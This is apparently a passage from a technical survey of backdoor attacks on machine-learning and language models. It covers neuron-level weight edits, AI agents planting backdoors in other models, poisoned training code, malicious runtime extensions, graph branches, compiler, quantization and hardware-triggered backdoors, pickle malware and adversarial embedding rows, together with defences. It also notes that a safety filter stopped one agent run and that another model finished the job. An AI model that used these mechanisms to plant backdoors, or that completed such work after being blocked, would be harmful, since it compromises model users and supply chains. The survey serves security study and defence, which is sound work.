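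Another limit is that the success rates come from recorded contexts. The researchers gave the model a fixed text and checked its most likely token at each step, supplying the earlier payload tokens themselves. Testing this way also makes a false trigger rate of zero easier to achieve, because a trigger-free recording always continues with the recorded token. If the first neuron fires by mistake, the token that would activate the second never enters the text.

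A smaller test on Nemotron let the model write freely for up to two responses, with real feedback from its tools. The ASR stayed at 98.7% when the trigger was in the agent's working text and 98.9% when it was a phrase in the user's request. But with the working-text trigger, the payload also appeared in 0.14% of the trigger-free runs, or about three of 2,169. That is rare, but a busy agent could produce the payload often enough for someone to notice.

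The exact wording also has to suit the agent program that runs the model, because different programs expect commands in different formats. Zeng and colleagues fitted one 60-neuron edit to Qwen3.6-27B using 15 formats. Its attack success rate was 26% and 75% on two agent programs whose formats were among the 15, and 40% on a third whose format was not. In 88 of the 96 failures on the program with the 26% rate, every token of the command was right and the mistake was in the surrounding syntax. The backdoor is therefore much less reliable if the attacker doesn't know which agent program the victim uses.

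Ordinary benchmarks would probably not have exposed the edits. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that chance could easily produce with one attempt per task. But Zeng and colleagues could detect most of their own edits by inspecting the weights.

### AI agents as the editors

In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2, to design and plant backdoors in five vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. Three of the models check images for unsafe content, and the payload was a verdict of "safe". The other two answer questions about text in images, and the payload was the answer "1337". The trigger was a pattern that changed each pixel value by at most four levels, too faint for a person to see.

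Each agent worked offline with 50 sample images. It could run the target model and study its internal values, but its instructions ruled out training, gradients and automated search. A separate server tested candidate edits on another 50 images and returned only overall scores. The agents then refined their edits over one to two and a half hours.

| Target model | Task | ASR on three benchmarks | Share of weights changed | Cost per run |
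|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard-0.5B | Image moderation | 93–98% | 0.003% | $23 |
| QwenGuard-3B | Image moderation | at least 98% | 0.019–0.023% | $15–19 |
| ShieldGemma 2-4B | Image moderation | at least 98% | 0.0003–0.015% | $10–29 |
| PaliGemma-3B | Reading text | 100% | 0.014% | $10 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Reading text | 78–100% | 0.003% | $21 |

Scores on clean images changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. This means little on one of the moderation benchmarks, because the unedited models scored only about 0.5 on it.

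For the models that write out an answer, the agents built nearly the same design as Lazarus, with one repurposed neuron for each token of the payload. To get the signal there from the image, they built a detector for the pattern where the image enters the model, and carried its signal through little-used neurons to the part that writes text. On ShieldGemma 2, which only chooses between "yes" and "no", Opus raised the score for "no" in the final layer, while Mythos made the image-processing part output the representation of a blank grey image whenever the trigger was present. The rest of the model then correctly judged the grey image to be safe.

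The backdoors failed most often on tall, narrow images. Qwen2-VL's 78% attack success rate came from scanned receipts, where the rate was 100% on images less than 1.5 times as tall as they were wide but 55% on those two to three times as tall. When the backdoor failed, the model still never gave its original answer and instead produced a garbled version of "1337". A receipt-scanning service would therefore still return wrong answers in those cases, though they would be easier to notice.

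Anthropic's safety filters stopped one of the eight reported runs, in which Mythos was editing LlavaGuard. Opus completed the job on the same model.

### Who can mount such an attack

Hong and colleagues needed people who understood each network well enough to rebuild parts of it. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, found the central idea of Lazarus in February 2026, and the researchers spent the following months formalising and testing it. In TrojanMaxxing, the agents also worked out the design for each new model. Money and expertise in neural networks therefore matter less than they did.

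Dabholkar and colleagues go further, saying an attacker can succeed by simply "asking an agent to do it". Their own agents had more help than that, including a written method to follow, editing tools and a server that scored each attempt. Two other studies from November 2026 give some idea of how much such help matters.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a cheap model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, to plant a backdoor in three language models by editing their weights, which numbered 0.8 to 3 billion per model. The backdoor was meant to make a model call a positive review negative if a particular symbol followed it. DeepSeek received a plain-text description of the backdoor and several hundred labelled reviews, but no advice on where to edit. Over 18 runs, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.2%. The average run cost $1.74 and took 16.5 minutes on one consumer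 graphics card. One run changed only the 6,144 weights of a single neuron, in a model with 1.24 billion weights.

*Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026) tested five AI models under harder conditions. The AI models could read and change the target model's weights, but had no example data and could not run the target. All five succeeded on a small network for handwritten digits, where GPT-6 Astra changed just six weights. Four succeeded on a larger image classifier, though some badly damaged its accuracy. On a language model with 0.5 billion weights, Astra reached 100% and none of the others got above 3.5%.

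DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was one of the four that failed on the language model, although it succeeded in all 18 of Liu and colleagues' runs. The tasks and target models differed, but the most likely explanation is that Liu and colleagues let it measure the target model's internal values and test its edits. Its first attempts in their study also raised the error rate on strings similar to the trigger by 25 to 55 percentage points, and it needed several rounds of testing to reduce the increase to below 4 points on average. A weaker AI model can apparently plant a backdoor if it can experiment on the target, and anyone who has downloaded the target can easily let it do so.

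These studies used small models or simple payloads, and most measured only a few runs per target. Wang and colleagues lacked complete records of editing attempts, so their results cannot show how often a new request would succeed. Relying on these limits would still be unwise, because an attacker needs only one successful edit and can discard the failures.

Conventional methods were already fast. Tanveer's gradient-guided search took 332 seconds to make Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion weights, produce a short marker, and it changed about 0.0002% of those weights. The main change is that an attacker no longer needs to know how to write such a search or where to apply it.

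The attacker still has to get the edited weights to the victim, either by persuading people to use an altered copy of an open model or by gaining access to a company's private model. AI agents that edit weights don't make either of these easier, but they do make existing access more dangerous, because an employee who can overwrite a checkpoint but knows little about neural networks could now use an agent to plant a precise backdoor.

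### Changing weights in running memory

An attacker can also leave the checkpoint alone and change the copy of the weights loaded into a server's memory. The simplest way is a runtime edit, in which a program with write access to that memory replaces some of the weights. This usually requires administrator rights on the server or control of the inference software, so the attacker has already broken in or works there. With such access, a Lazarus-style edit of 21 vectors would be a small change.

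An attacker with less direct access may still be able to change a weight by flipping one of the bits (ones and zeros) that represent it in memory. A single flip can change the weight greatly. If a weight is an 8-bit whole number between −128 and 127, flipping its first bit turns 5 into −123. In some memory chips, a program can flip bits in memory it has no permission to write to by accessing neighbouring rows very rapidly. This technique, called Rowhammer, generally requires running code on the same physical machine as the model. The attacker also has to know roughly where the important weights are and find bits there that will flip. Error-correcting memory makes the attack harder.

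Bit flips give much coarser control than an ordinary edit, so the attacker must find a few weights where a large change has the right effect. Hong and colleagues describe how Rakin and colleagues had earlier searched for such weights to create backdoors. The six-weight edit of the digit network shows that changing very few weights can sometimes be enough, but Astra could set those weights to any value. Lazarus would be a poor fit for bit flips because it rewrites thousands of numbers for each token of the payload.

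Changes to the weights in memory normally disappear when the server reloads them from a clean file. They persist only if the attacker repeats them after each restart or someone saves the altered weights as a new checkpoint.

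## Planting a backdoor in code, model files and format conversion

An attacker can install a backdoor by controlling any of the software that trains, saves, loads or converts a model's weights, or that runs the model. Some of these attacks leave the weights unchanged. Others put the backdoor in the weights without altering the training script, or prepare weights that produce normal outputs until a later step changes the arithmetic.

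| What the attacker changes | When the change acts | What a check of the stored weights alone can find |
|---|---|---|
| Loss calculation in the training code | During training | A backdoor, but no poisoned dataset to explain it |
| Extension to the training runtime | During training | A backdoor, with perhaps one poisoned example in the data |
| Computation graph | Whenever the model runs | Nothing |
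| Compiler | During compilation | Nothing |
| Code inside a model file | When someone loads the file | Nothing |
| Chat template | With every message | Nothing |
| Weights prepared for a particular conversion or chip | After the conversion, or on that chip | A model that passes tests in its original form |

### Training code that makes its own poison

Data poisoning requires somebody to get bad examples into the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, avoided this by changing the code that computes the loss. Their code takes each batch of ordinary examples, makes copies with the trigger and the attacker's labels, and computes a second loss on the copies. It then returns

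ℓ = α₀ × ℓ_main + α₁ × ℓ_backdoor

in place of the ordinary loss, and the rest of the training program lowers this number as usual. The triggered copies exist only briefly in memory, so an audit of the dataset finds nothing.

The attack is "blind" because the attacker never sees the data, the training run or the finished model. This makes the two α's hard to choose in advance, since the model won't learn the backdoor if α₁ is too small and will do worse on the ordinary task if it is too large. The code therefore sets them during training. It computes the gradient of each loss, a vector showing how that loss changes with each weight, then picks α's that add up to 1 and make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. If the two gradients are at right angles and the backdoor's is three times as long, α₀ is 0.9 and α₁ is 0.1, which keeps the backdoor from dominating.

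Automatic balancing helped, but the attack also worked without it. In one test, the model read two-digit numbers, but one trigger made it add the digits and another made it multiply them. With automatic balancing, the model read 96.0% of ordinary images correctly and gave the attacker's answer on about 95% of triggered ones. With fixed, equal α's, the figures were 94.5% and 93–94%.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a model trained from scratch was 65.3% accurate with or without the backdoor, and it labelled 99% of triggered images "hen". In a pre-trained model, changing a single pixel was enough to trigger the backdoor, and accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.9%. In a subtler attack, a model that counted faces in a photo switched to identifying four chosen people, with 62% accuracy. In another, a model that judged film reviews called 98% of those mentioning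 a certain director positive, a trigger that ordinary reviewers supply without the attacker's involvement.

A careful reader of the code could find this attack. But when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov looked at three of the most popular training libraries, the automated tests checked only the shape of the loss, not its value. The attack's extra calculations also take time and memory, but few users know how long a clean run should take on their machines. The finished weights contain the backdoor, so methods for examining a model still apply.

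### A malicious component in the runtime

An attacker can leave the training script clean as well and tamper with the runtime, the software that carries out the script's calculations on a particular chip. Most runtimes accept extensions from other companies because no single developer can support every chip. Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *(A)iSpy*, built a malicious extension called AiSPY for the widely used ONNX Runtime. It can read and change the gradients after the script has computed them and before the weights change. The extension needs only ordinary user permissions, and a developer might install it as a package advertised to speed up training.

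AiSPY makes a tiny amount of poison go a long way. The attacker adds one image to the training data, with a trigger, the wrong label and a faint noise pattern c that the extension also stores. For every training image x, the extension computes

score = (x · c) / (c · c).

Ordinary images are unrelated to c and score close to zero, while an image containing c at strength α scores about α. The pattern covers the whole image, so the score stays high after the random crops and colour changes that training programs usually apply. When the extension finds the marked image, it subtracts the pattern, repeats the image in the next 200 batches and multiplies the resulting gradients by five.

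With a small white patch as the trigger, one poisoned image gave an attack success rate of 97.2% on CIFAR-10, 94.7% on CIFAR-100 and 92.9% on ImageNet. Without the extension, the rate never exceeded 0.3%. The paper's text gives "over 97%" for all three datasets, but its table doesn't support this. Rahaman and colleagues explain the result as a thousandfold amplification, from 0.02% poison to an effective 20%. But one image among the 50,000 in CIFAR-10 is only 0.002%, so the same amplification would give 2%. Either the extension repeats the image more often than they state, or the backdoor needs less amplification than they suggest.

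The extension isn't part of the finished model. An exported model had the same 49 operations as a clean one, so comparing their structures showed no difference. The backdoor is in the weights, though, and Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that amplification doesn't make an easily detected backdoor any harder to find by inspecting the model. Five malware scanners failed to identify the extension, but no public rule set covers this kind of attack yet, so the result is weak evidence of what scanners could do.

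A similar extension in the serving runtime can change a clean model's outputs directly. Examining the weights can't reveal this, because nothing is wrong with them. How much such an extension can do depends on the runtime. A plugin for NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, receives only the inputs to its own operation.

### Extra branches in the computation graph

A model's computation graph is the list of operations it performs and the connections between them. An attacker who adds a branch to the graph can turn the honest model f_θ into

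g(x) = (1 − d(x)) × f_θ(x) + d(x) × p,

where p is the payload and d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The detector d can consist of fixed operations, such as comparing a few pixels with a set colour, and need not have any trainable weights.

Such a backdoor can therefore survive retraining. On clean data d(x) is always 0, so training adjusts θ and leaves the branch alone. The branch remains even if the customer resets θ to random numbers and trains again. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, describes an experiment in which Langford and colleagues fully reset the weights and retrained on clean ImageNet data. Their architectural backdoor still had an attack success rate of 96.2%, while the rate for a BadNets backdoor in the weights fell below 2%.

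The security company HiddenLayer calls its version of this attack ShadowLogic. According to SecurityWeek's *ShadowLogic Attack Targets AI Model Graphs to Create Codeless Backdoors*, the company built examples for an image classifier, an object detector and the small language model Phi-3 Mini. In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) later compared a ShadowLogic backdoor with one planted by fine-tuning. Their model classified camera images by whether they contained a person, and each backdoor was meant to make it answer "no person" when a red square appeared in the corner of the image.

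| Model | Accuracy on clean images | Payload on triggered images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuned backdoor after clean fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu say that clean fine-tuning more than halved the second backdoor's effectiveness. It seems to have removed the backdoor completely, since the original model gave the same answer on 36.2% of triggered images. The comparison makes ShadowLogic look somewhat better than it should, because the fine-tuned backdoor was so crude that it lowered accuracy by nine points. But the graph backdoor's result follows from the formula above and doesn't depend on the comparison. The branch also survived conversion to two common deployment formats, ONNX and TensorRT, because the converters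 treated it as part of the model.

A simple way to remove such a branch is to load only the weights into a trusted copy of the architecture, which leaves the attacker's graph behind. This is practical for a well-known open model with published code, but not for a precompiled file or an unusual design that exists only in the supplier's version. Inspecting the graph is less reliable. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an added branch.

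Servers often process several users' requests in one batch to save time. Childress and colleagues describe work by Küchler and colleagues in which a hidden branch leaks or alters other users' outputs in the same batch.

It isn't clear whether anybody has used these backdoors in a real attack. The security company Protect AI scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. The issues were of every kind, and only some of the models had suspicious branches. Childress and colleagues note that no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger these branches, so they may well be harmless.

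### Compilers, malicious and honest

Before deployment, developers often run a model through a compiler, which translates its graph into fast instructions for a particular chip. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a popular compiler, so that it added a trigger detector and a payload to every model it compiled. The backdoor didn't exist until compilation, so the dataset, architecture and weights were clean. It worked on every input containing the trigger and had no effect on clean inputs.

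The trigger was a pattern of repetition, such as the spacing between occurrences of a common word, or tiny changes in a 10-by-10 patch of an image. Clifford and colleagues measured how hard each would be to guess. The text example used seven gaps of up to nine words, giving 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible patterns (22 bits). The image patch had 300 values across three colour channels, and each either matched or didn't, giving 2³⁰⁰ patterns. The text pattern never occurred in Wikipedia, so ordinary testing would be very unlikely to activate the backdoor. A defender who knew the style of trigger could still test all 4.8 million text patterns, but not all 2³⁰⁰ image patterns.

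The compiled program contains evidence of the backdoor. The researchers decompiled an infected language model and found the detector because they knew what to look for. It added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of several tens of thousands of lines.

*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor using official, unmodified compilers by preparing the model instead. The attacker therefore doesn't have to get a malicious compiler onto the victim's machine, contribute code to an honest compiler project, or persuade people to download models that are already compiled.

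Their attack exploits rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Compilers reorder and merge operations to save time. In the team's tests, this changed the outputs of ordinary models by about one part in a million or less and never altered a label. The attack uses this small difference to activate the backdoor. Suppose that when the trigger is present, a value inside the model is 0.5000001 before compilation and 0.5000003 afterwards, and that it is lower in both versions when the trigger is absent. The attacker subtracts 0.5000002 from it just before a step that turns negative numbers into zero. The result is above zero only in the compiled model with the trigger present, and the attacker trains the later layers to give the payload whenever it is above zero.

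Chen and colleagues tested backdoors that become active only when a model is compiled, using six image classifiers, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance would predict. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100%. Four backdoor detectors scored the uncompiled models much like clean ones, which was the right result. The detectors needed to be run on the compiled models, because the backdoor wasn't active until then.

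The attacker has to anticipate the victim's setup to some extent. Some backdoors worked under every compiler the team tried. Another, tuned to one compiler on a GPU, succeeded 99.8% of the time in that setting but only at chance level in the five others.

The paper also reports "natural triggers", which nobody planted, in 31 of the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. Chen and colleagues searched for images on which a model's top two labels were almost tied, so that compilation could change which label ranked first, and then kept the parts of each image that mattered. The instability is real, but it is closer to an adversarial example than to a backdoor.

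### Model files that run code

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Many older models use pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and an attacker can add instructions to run any program. The *Communications of the ACM* overview *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* lists malicious code in a model's files separately from a backdoor in the model's behavior.

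Malicious code in a model file and a backdoor in the model's weights need different defences. For example, a pickle file could contain an image classifier that works perfectly, along with code that steals the passwords of whoever loads the file. The theft happens even if the model never classifies an image. A malware scanner may catch this code, and using a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers without executable code, prevents the attack. A backdoor in the weights runs no code of its own, and safetensors stores it unchanged.

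Some attacks combine the two. In Sleepy Pickle, developed by the security company Trail of Bits, code in the file changes the model as it loads, so the stored weights can be clean while the ones in memory contain a backdoor. If a team moves to a safer format by loading the pickle file in the normal way and saving the result as safetensors, the new file will contain no malware but may contain the altered weights.

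Sleepy Pickle's code is lost when a user fine-tunes the model and saves it to a new file. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* describes a version called Sticky Pickle that gets around this. When someone loads the file, the code attaches a hidden copy of itself to the model in memory and changes the function that Python uses to save pickle files, so that each new version saved this way also contains the code. Deleting the original download no longer helps, since every later version saved as a pickle file may be infected.

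The chat template, which wraps each message before the model reads it, is a less obvious place to hide a backdoor. It is a program that can contain conditions, so an altered template could insert an extra instruction whenever a message mentions a certain company. The model would read that instruction as though it came from the developer, and the deployed system would have a backdoor even though the model itself is unaltered. This method is less certain to work than a branch in the graph, because the model has to follow the inserted instruction. A template is also readable text, usually short, and easy for a defender to compare with the original developer's copy.

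### Quantization and fine-tuning as the switch

An attacker can choose weights so that rounding them during quantization switches on a behaviour. For example, a neuron might multiply three inputs by three weights, add the results and fire if the total is above 2. The trigger sets all three inputs to 1, while ordinary text sets at most two of them to 1 and leaves the rest at 0. The quantizer rounds each weight to the nearest whole number.

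| Version | Weights | Total with two inputs on | Total with the trigger | Fires on the trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | No |
| Quantized | 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | Yes |

Only the rounded version fires, and only on the trigger. Rounding errors in a normal model go in both directions and largely cancel out, but the attacker has arranged for all three errors here to push the total up.

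An attacker can also work backwards from the quantized model. Every weight between 0.5 and 1.5 rounds to 1, so an attacker can start with a working backdoor at 1, 1, 1, lower each weight to 0.6, and still get the same quantized model. Egashira and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). They first trained a model to misbehave and calculated the range in which each weight would round to the same number. They then trained the bad behaviour away while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model behaves well, but the bad behaviour returns when users quantize it, and this can happen without any trigger in the input.

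Their 2025 sequel dealt with GGUF, a popular file format for running models on personal computers. Its more advanced rounding methods choose settings for a whole block of weights at once, so changing one weight can affect how its neighbours round. This makes exact ranges hard to calculate, so the sequel estimated them from measured rounding errors. Clifford and colleagues also list an earlier quantization backdoor in image classifiers, with an average attack success rate of 99.7% and no loss of accuracy.

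This attack matters most to customers who test the original model carefully and then quantize it. People who download a stranger's quantized copy face a simpler attack, because the stranger can put a backdoor directly into that copy without making a full-precision version that looks harmless.

The customer's own fine-tuning can also activate a backdoor. The attacker can't know exactly what data the customer will use, so they simulate fine-tuning on other data while training the model, and favor weights that behave well before the simulated steps and badly after them. Gloaguen and colleagues demonstrated this with language models in *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (2025). A safety test on the downloaded model would run before the bad behavior appears, so the customer has to repeat it after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning data are harmless.

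### The same weights on different hardware

Two chips can also round the same calculation differently. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is exactly 1. An NVIDIA A100 returns 0.99999994 and the newer H100 returns 0.99999905, because they add the terms in different orders.

Möller and colleagues used such differences to make an image classifier label the same image differently on two GPUs. They picked an image and adjusted the model until its top two labels for that image were almost tied. They then tried many slightly altered versions of the model, some with the order of the additions changed and some with five bits of the weights flipped, until the two GPUs disagreed. This worked at least 94% of the time for every pairing of five GPU setups except one, where the two setups produced bit-for-bit identical results.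 The altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance.

The attack affects only images the attacker has chosen in advance. Success fell as the number of such images rose, and the attack became ineffective beyond four. It could still frustrate an investigation, because an engineer who takes an image that a production system misclassified and reruns it on a development machine with a different GPU gets the correct label.

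In a demonstration from November 2026, the security company CertiK typed a greeting into the coding agent Codex, which had permission to run commands. The agent opened the Calculator app when the model ran on a Mac, but only replied politely when it ran on an NVIDIA A100. The weight files on the two machines had matching SHA-256 checksums, and the model contained no test for the name of the device.

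The difference came from how the two machines handled extremely small numbers. In bf16, the 16-bit format of these weights, some software replaces numbers smaller in magnitude than 2⁻¹²⁶ with zero. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) describes a test in which each machine doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰. The A100 got all of them right, and the Mac returned zero every time. CertiK taught a model to request the tool, then trained a gate inside it, on the A100, to suppress the request. The gate apparently depends on values that become zero on the Mac, so the request goes through there. A company that audited this model on a rented NVIDIA server and then installed the same file on employees' Macs would miss the backdoor.

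Neither of these attacks tampers with the hardware. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) considers a dishonest supplier who receives a customer's language model and builds a custom chip to run it. The supplier puts part of the backdoor in the chip and part in the model, whose weights it edits. A small circuit on the chip checks whether a few of the model's internal values are in a particular order, for instance whether the first is larger than the second. One such comparison could easily hold by chance, but if ten each held half the time, independently, all ten would hold only about once in 1,000 checks. When every comparison holds, the circuit writes a rare pattern of values into a later layer, and the edited weights respond to that pattern with the payload.

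On any other chip the pattern never appears, so the edited model behaves normally even when the trigger is present. On the compromised chip, the attack succeeded up to 99.5% of the time. It also worked with triggers that the model itself wrote while answering, which a filter on users' requests would miss. With these triggers, it succeeded up to 99.9% of the time when the payload was a refusal. The attack requires a supplier with access to both the model and the chip design, so it doesn't threaten someone who runs a downloaded model on a standard GPU. A customer who buys a compromised device can test the model and chip together only by sending requests, and will find the backdoor only if one of them sets off the trigger.

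## Adversarial vectors stored inside the model

An attacker who can edit a model file can make a single word the trigger without a custom chip, by replacing the row of numbers that represents that word in the model's embedding table.

### Changing one row

The tokenizer gives each token a number that the model uses to find the token's row in the embedding table, and every later layer works from those rows. The toy table below has three numbers per row, and the attacker has changed the row for the rare token "mn".

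| Token | Original row | Row after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| film | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 |
| was | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.1 |
| dull | −0.9, 0.2, 0.3 | −0.9, 0.2, 0.3 |
| mn | 0.0, 0.0, 2.0 | 2.0, 0.0, 0.0 |

Suppose the rest of the model adds the rows together and labels a review positive if the first number of the total is above zero. "Film was dull" gives 0.1 + 0.0 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the review is labeled negative. Adding "mn" makes no difference with the original table, but with the edited one it raises the first number to 1.2, and the review is labeled positive.

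A review without "mn" never uses the edited row, so the model's answer stays exactly the same. The exception is a model that also uses the table to score possible next tokens, because the edited row can then change how often the model writes "mn". Most other backdoors slightly change the model's answers even when the trigger is absent.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, carried out this attack on BERT, an early language model, after training it to classify text. They inserted a rare word into many sentences and adjusted only that word's row until the model gave the attacker's label. After each adjustment they rescaled the row to its original length, as in the toy table, so a check for unusually long rows would miss it. They didn't need the victim's data, because a row trained on Wikipedia sentences to override almost any sentence will also override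 one from a film review. They report almost no failures and no loss of accuracy on clean test sets.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) describes "Embedding Surgery", a technique that predates the 2021 attack and replaced the rows of trigger words to help a backdoor survive fine-tuning. It was an addition to an attack that also retrained the model, whereas the 2021 attack changed only one row.

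### Vectors for models that write text

Yang, Backes and colleagues (2024) did the same with chat models in *SOS! Soft Prompt Attack Against Open-Source Large Language Models*. They used soft-prompt tuning, which adds a trainable vector to the input's embeddings and adjusts it, while the model's weights stay fixed, until the model writes the desired answer. The attacker can then store the vector as any token's row in the embedding table, so they don't have to choose the trigger in advance.

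A vector built from ten examples made Vicuna-7B write a fixed sentence word for word in 999 of 1,000 tests. Another vector made Mistral repeat its confidential standing instructions exactly in 98 of 100 tests. With a third, Vicuna-7B refused only four of 100 harmful requests.

The SOS attack changes the model file's checksum because it edits the embedding table, which is stored in that file. The SOS paper describes the model's weights as unchanged, but this is true only of the layers. The attack is more likely to reach people who download somebody else's converted copy, for which they may have no official checksum. Such copies are popular; one user's quantized version of Llama 2 had 248,317 downloads in March 2024.

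*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a stored vector that wastes computing time. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The vector made words such as "Wait" and "But" more likely after each step, so the model kept reconsidering and never finished. With the vector stored under a trigger, all four models tested ran to their output limit every time on three sets of questions.

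In a preliminary test on one model, the average answer grew from 921 tokens to the 4,000-token limit, and the time taken rose from 26 to 103 seconds. A cap on output length therefore limits the damage from each request, though an attacker could send many requests.

The vector lies between the embeddings of real tokens. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with the nearest of these, the change was large enough to stop the attack. Someone who can only type text therefore can't supply the vector unless an attacker has already put it in the embedding table.

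### EmbedX

*EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) connects several trigger words to one vector, so that a single backdoor can work for people with different vocabularies or languages. The method first freezes the model and searches for a vector that produces the payload. It then fine-tunes the model to respond to this vector, while penalising internal differences between inputs with and without it. Finally, it moves the trigger words' rows in the embedding table towards the vector. The attack therefore changes the model's layers as well as its embedding table.

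The last step took about half a second when adding a second trigger word, compared with about 400 seconds for retraining a conventional backdoor on the same task. On four classification datasets and four models, the attack success rate was 100% for every trigger word, and accuracy on clean inputs was between 89% and 98%. On a writing task with everyday trigger words such as "report" and "truck", the attack success rate was 98–99% and the false trigger rate was 1%. Victims would often type such words themselves, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

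In the same paper, the 2021 method of replacing one row had an attack success rate of 72.5%, compared with 99.0% for EmbedX. But SOS got almost perfect results without retraining the layers, so an attacker doesn't always have to. The models and payloads differed, so it is hard to say how much the extra training contributes.

Yan and colleagues tested four defences. The simplest deletes words that make a sentence less predictable. It caught 74% of triggers on a dataset with rare and misspelled trigger words, but only 18% on the writing task with common ones. False alarm rates were 11% to 21%, too high for most services. The table gives the results of the other three defences. The attack success rate (ASR) was 100% before they were applied.

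| Defence | ASR with the defence | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing tokens with unusual embeddings | 72–86% | −0.4 to −3.0 points |
| TextGuard, one trigger word | 62% | −22.0 points |
| TextGuard, three trigger words | 100% | −0.4 points |
| BEEAR, full EmbedX attack | 82% | None |
| BEEAR, attack without the penalties | 44.5% | −0.1 points |

TextGuard trains several classifiers on different parts of each sentence and takes a majority vote. With three trigger words, too many parts contained one for the vote to work. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes BEEAR as searching for a change to the embeddings that produces harmful behaviour, then training the model to answer safely despite it. BEEAR relies on triggers shifting the model's internal values in a fairly uniform way, but the penalties in EmbedX reduce this shift. None of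 these defences compares the model with a trusted original.

### How a stored row survives, and how to remove it

Fine-tuning changes an embedding row only when the row affects the loss, which happens only on batches that contain its token. If "mn" never appears in the customer's data, plain gradient descent leaves its row exactly as the attacker wrote it. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, 10,000 steps shrink the row by only about 0.1%. Fine-tuning with an adapter often leaves the whole embedding table frozen.

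The backdoor can still weaken because the later layers change and may respond differently to the same vector. Rows for common words also receive many more updates. If the model also uses its embedding table to score next tokens, training can adjust every row at every step, including rows for words missing from the data.

EmbedX's own test of whether its backdoor survives fine-tuning is hard to interpret. The attack success rate was still 100% after fine-tuning on 2,000 additional examples and 87% after 3,000. But clean accuracy fell from 96% after 1,000 examples to 69% after 2,000 and 48% after 3,000, so a customer would probably have rejected the model anyway.

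The most direct way to find an edited row is to compare the embedding table with the base model's. If the copy is supposed to be identical, subtracting one table from the other gives zero except in the edited rows. Fine-tuning makes many small changes, so the suspicious rows are those that changed a lot even though their tokens rarely occur in the training data. If the copy is quantized, the defender can quantize the official model with the same settings before comparing the tables.

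Restoring the official row removes the vector. Resetting the row to random numbers also removes it, but the model loses the word's meaning, so this suits unused tokens. If the attacker added a new token, restoring the official tokenizer helps because it won't produce that token's number, so the model will never look up the row. This doesn't fix an altered row for an existing token. Switching to an entirely different tokenizer would get rid of the old rows, but the model would need a new table and substantial retraining.

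A defender without the base model can test every token. Llama 2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so trying each with ten prompts takes 320,000 runs, which is feasible for a small model. This only works if one token is enough to activate the backdoor and the defender can recognise the payload. If the trigger is two tokens in a fixed order, there are about a billion combinations to test.

Restoring the rows only partly repairs a model attacked with EmbedX. The fine-tuned layers could still respond to the vector, and anyone who regained write access could connect a new word to it within a second. Restoring the complete base model avoids this. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) proposes a less drastic repair for a related attack, in which ordinary poisoning plants several triggers with similar embeddings. The repair retrains only certain components, chosen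 by comparing weights layer by layer, and the paper reports that this removed the backdoor with few changes.

### Soft prompts and adapters

Developers can also store a soft prompt's vectors outside the embedding table, in a small file that the software loads and adds to the input each time the model runs. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes PoisonPrompt, an attack that trains these vectors so that the model works normally on clean inputs but produces chosen words when the input contains a trigger. The attack doesn't change the base model, so its checksum and embedding table still match the official ones. The backdoor lasts as long as the system loads the file, so deleting the file or replacing it with one trained from scratch removes it.

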